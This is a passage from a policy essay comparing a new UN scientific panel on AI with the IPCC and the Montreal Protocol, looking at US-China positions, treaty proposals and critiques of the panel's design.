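American voters had not divided by party over the danger of AI in 2025. Pew found that year that half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. That July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In 2026 Congress and about a dozen state legislatures were debating risk thresholds and reporting rules, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

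It is encouraging that Republicans and Democrats hold similar views on AI, but they were just as close on global warming in 1990, before it became a party issue, and AI could become one too. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap that may mostly reflect who was president.

Compensation is harder for AI than it was for ozone. The Montreal Protocol's fund could pay developing countries to switch from CFCs because the sums were small and the donors were rich. The biggest losers from strict limits on AI would be wealthy American and Chinese companies, and no fund could cover their losses.

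Poorer countries would have losses of their own. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A ban on publishing model weights would take away one of the few ways other countries can adapt the technology. The UN secretary-general has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which would pay for access to AI rather than for restraint. The panel thinks it may help countries pool computing power, data and talent.

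Access to safe AI systems could still be part of a bargain. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, a researcher who proposes a treaty for this purpose, gives a simplified account of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most countries did without nuclear weapons and in return could use nuclear power. An AI treaty might similarly offer safe systems to countries that agreed not to build dangerous ones, provided someone had safe systems to offer.

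### How the United States and China received the UN panel

The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

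The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected to attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports both statements. Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

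The American objection was about sovereignty and competition, so it reveals little about whether officials think AI is dangerous. China's vote also reveals little, because the panel cannot require any country to limit its AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the September brief's warnings without objection in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), but the incident had happened at an American company, so the story did China no harm.

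The panel also cannot assess military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from its mandate. Governments that fear falling behind a rival are likely to care a great deal about military uses, so the panel cannot inform an important part of the argument over restraint.

The United States and China seem to worry about some of the same risks. GCSP notes that China has published a framework for the risks of the most advanced AI. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. GCSP sees this as part of a wider agreement about catastrophic risks. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the opposite. Both could be right, since two governments can fear the same misuse and still compete for the technology, and keeping it from terrorists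 doesn't require either of them to give it up.

### The case for following the ozone and climate examples

In 2024 a group of experts advising the UN recommended a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that managing AI's risks will require coordination among parties with different interests, values and perceptions, who need a common account of the evidence before they can act together.

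That is a sensible argument for an assessment, as long as the assessment alone isn't expected to produce the action. When the panel launched its first report, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). Governments have been unable to claim ignorance about climate change for decades, and that has not been enough to produce the action needed.

Supporters can also point to something like Haas's epistemic community. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a 2024 meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western scientists agreed that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. These scientists also want governments to act. By Haas's theory, their influence will depend on whether officials in Washington and Beijing involve them in policymaking, and on agreement among experts as a whole, who are divided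 about AI.

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, and they initially agreed only to halve CFCs. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), which presents Montreal as a model for AI, says instead that representatives of all 198 UN member nations came together two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and agreed to phase out the chemicals. The actual history is arguably more useful to people who want a treaty on AI, because it shows that a small group can begin with a weak agreement and strengthen it. But CFC producers were developing substitutes while the agreement was being strengthened, whereas AI companies are developing more capable agents.

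Scher also counts the Montreal Protocol among the precedents for his treaty. He uses such cases to show that states have done similar things before "to some extent", but warns his audience against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to make one work.

### The case that the comparison misleads

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping talks between the two countries to a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal and no discussion of export controls or open-source policy. This plan suits a world in which few of the ten conditions fully hold, because neither country would have to give up anything valuable. For the same reason, it would do little about a danger caused by the AI race between them.

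Oweke believes that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity have shown how scientific advice can support collective action, but he stresses that the AI panel works differently. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but no government reviews or approves the AI panel's findings. Developing countries wanted the panel to have a closer link with governments, and richer countries refused. The panel can therefore write more freely, but governments can ignore its reports more easily because none has approved them. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

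A deeper objection is that atmospheric science is the wrong model for studying a product. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the first, which referred to "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who chose their goals. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies and overlook the developers' responsibility.

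Nobody designed the reaction between chlorine and ozone, so scientists could only discover how it worked and advise governments to keep chlorine out of the air. Companies, by contrast, choose how to train an AI system, what to connect it to and when to sell it. This difference matters because a government can require companies to make other choices, and may not need a worldwide scientific consensus first.

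But the criticism is a little unfair to the panel, which did write that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from AI-driven persuasion. Developers also cannot fully predict or explain what their systems will do, so scientists have plenty to discover. One of the panel's members, Qinghua Lu, draws on aviation and medicine, where independent checks and incident reports help to manage dangerous products. Bengio called for licences for the most advanced AI when he addressed the Security Council. A licensing authority could block a system's release until the company had shown it was safe, whereas the IPCC has no power over anyone's emissions.
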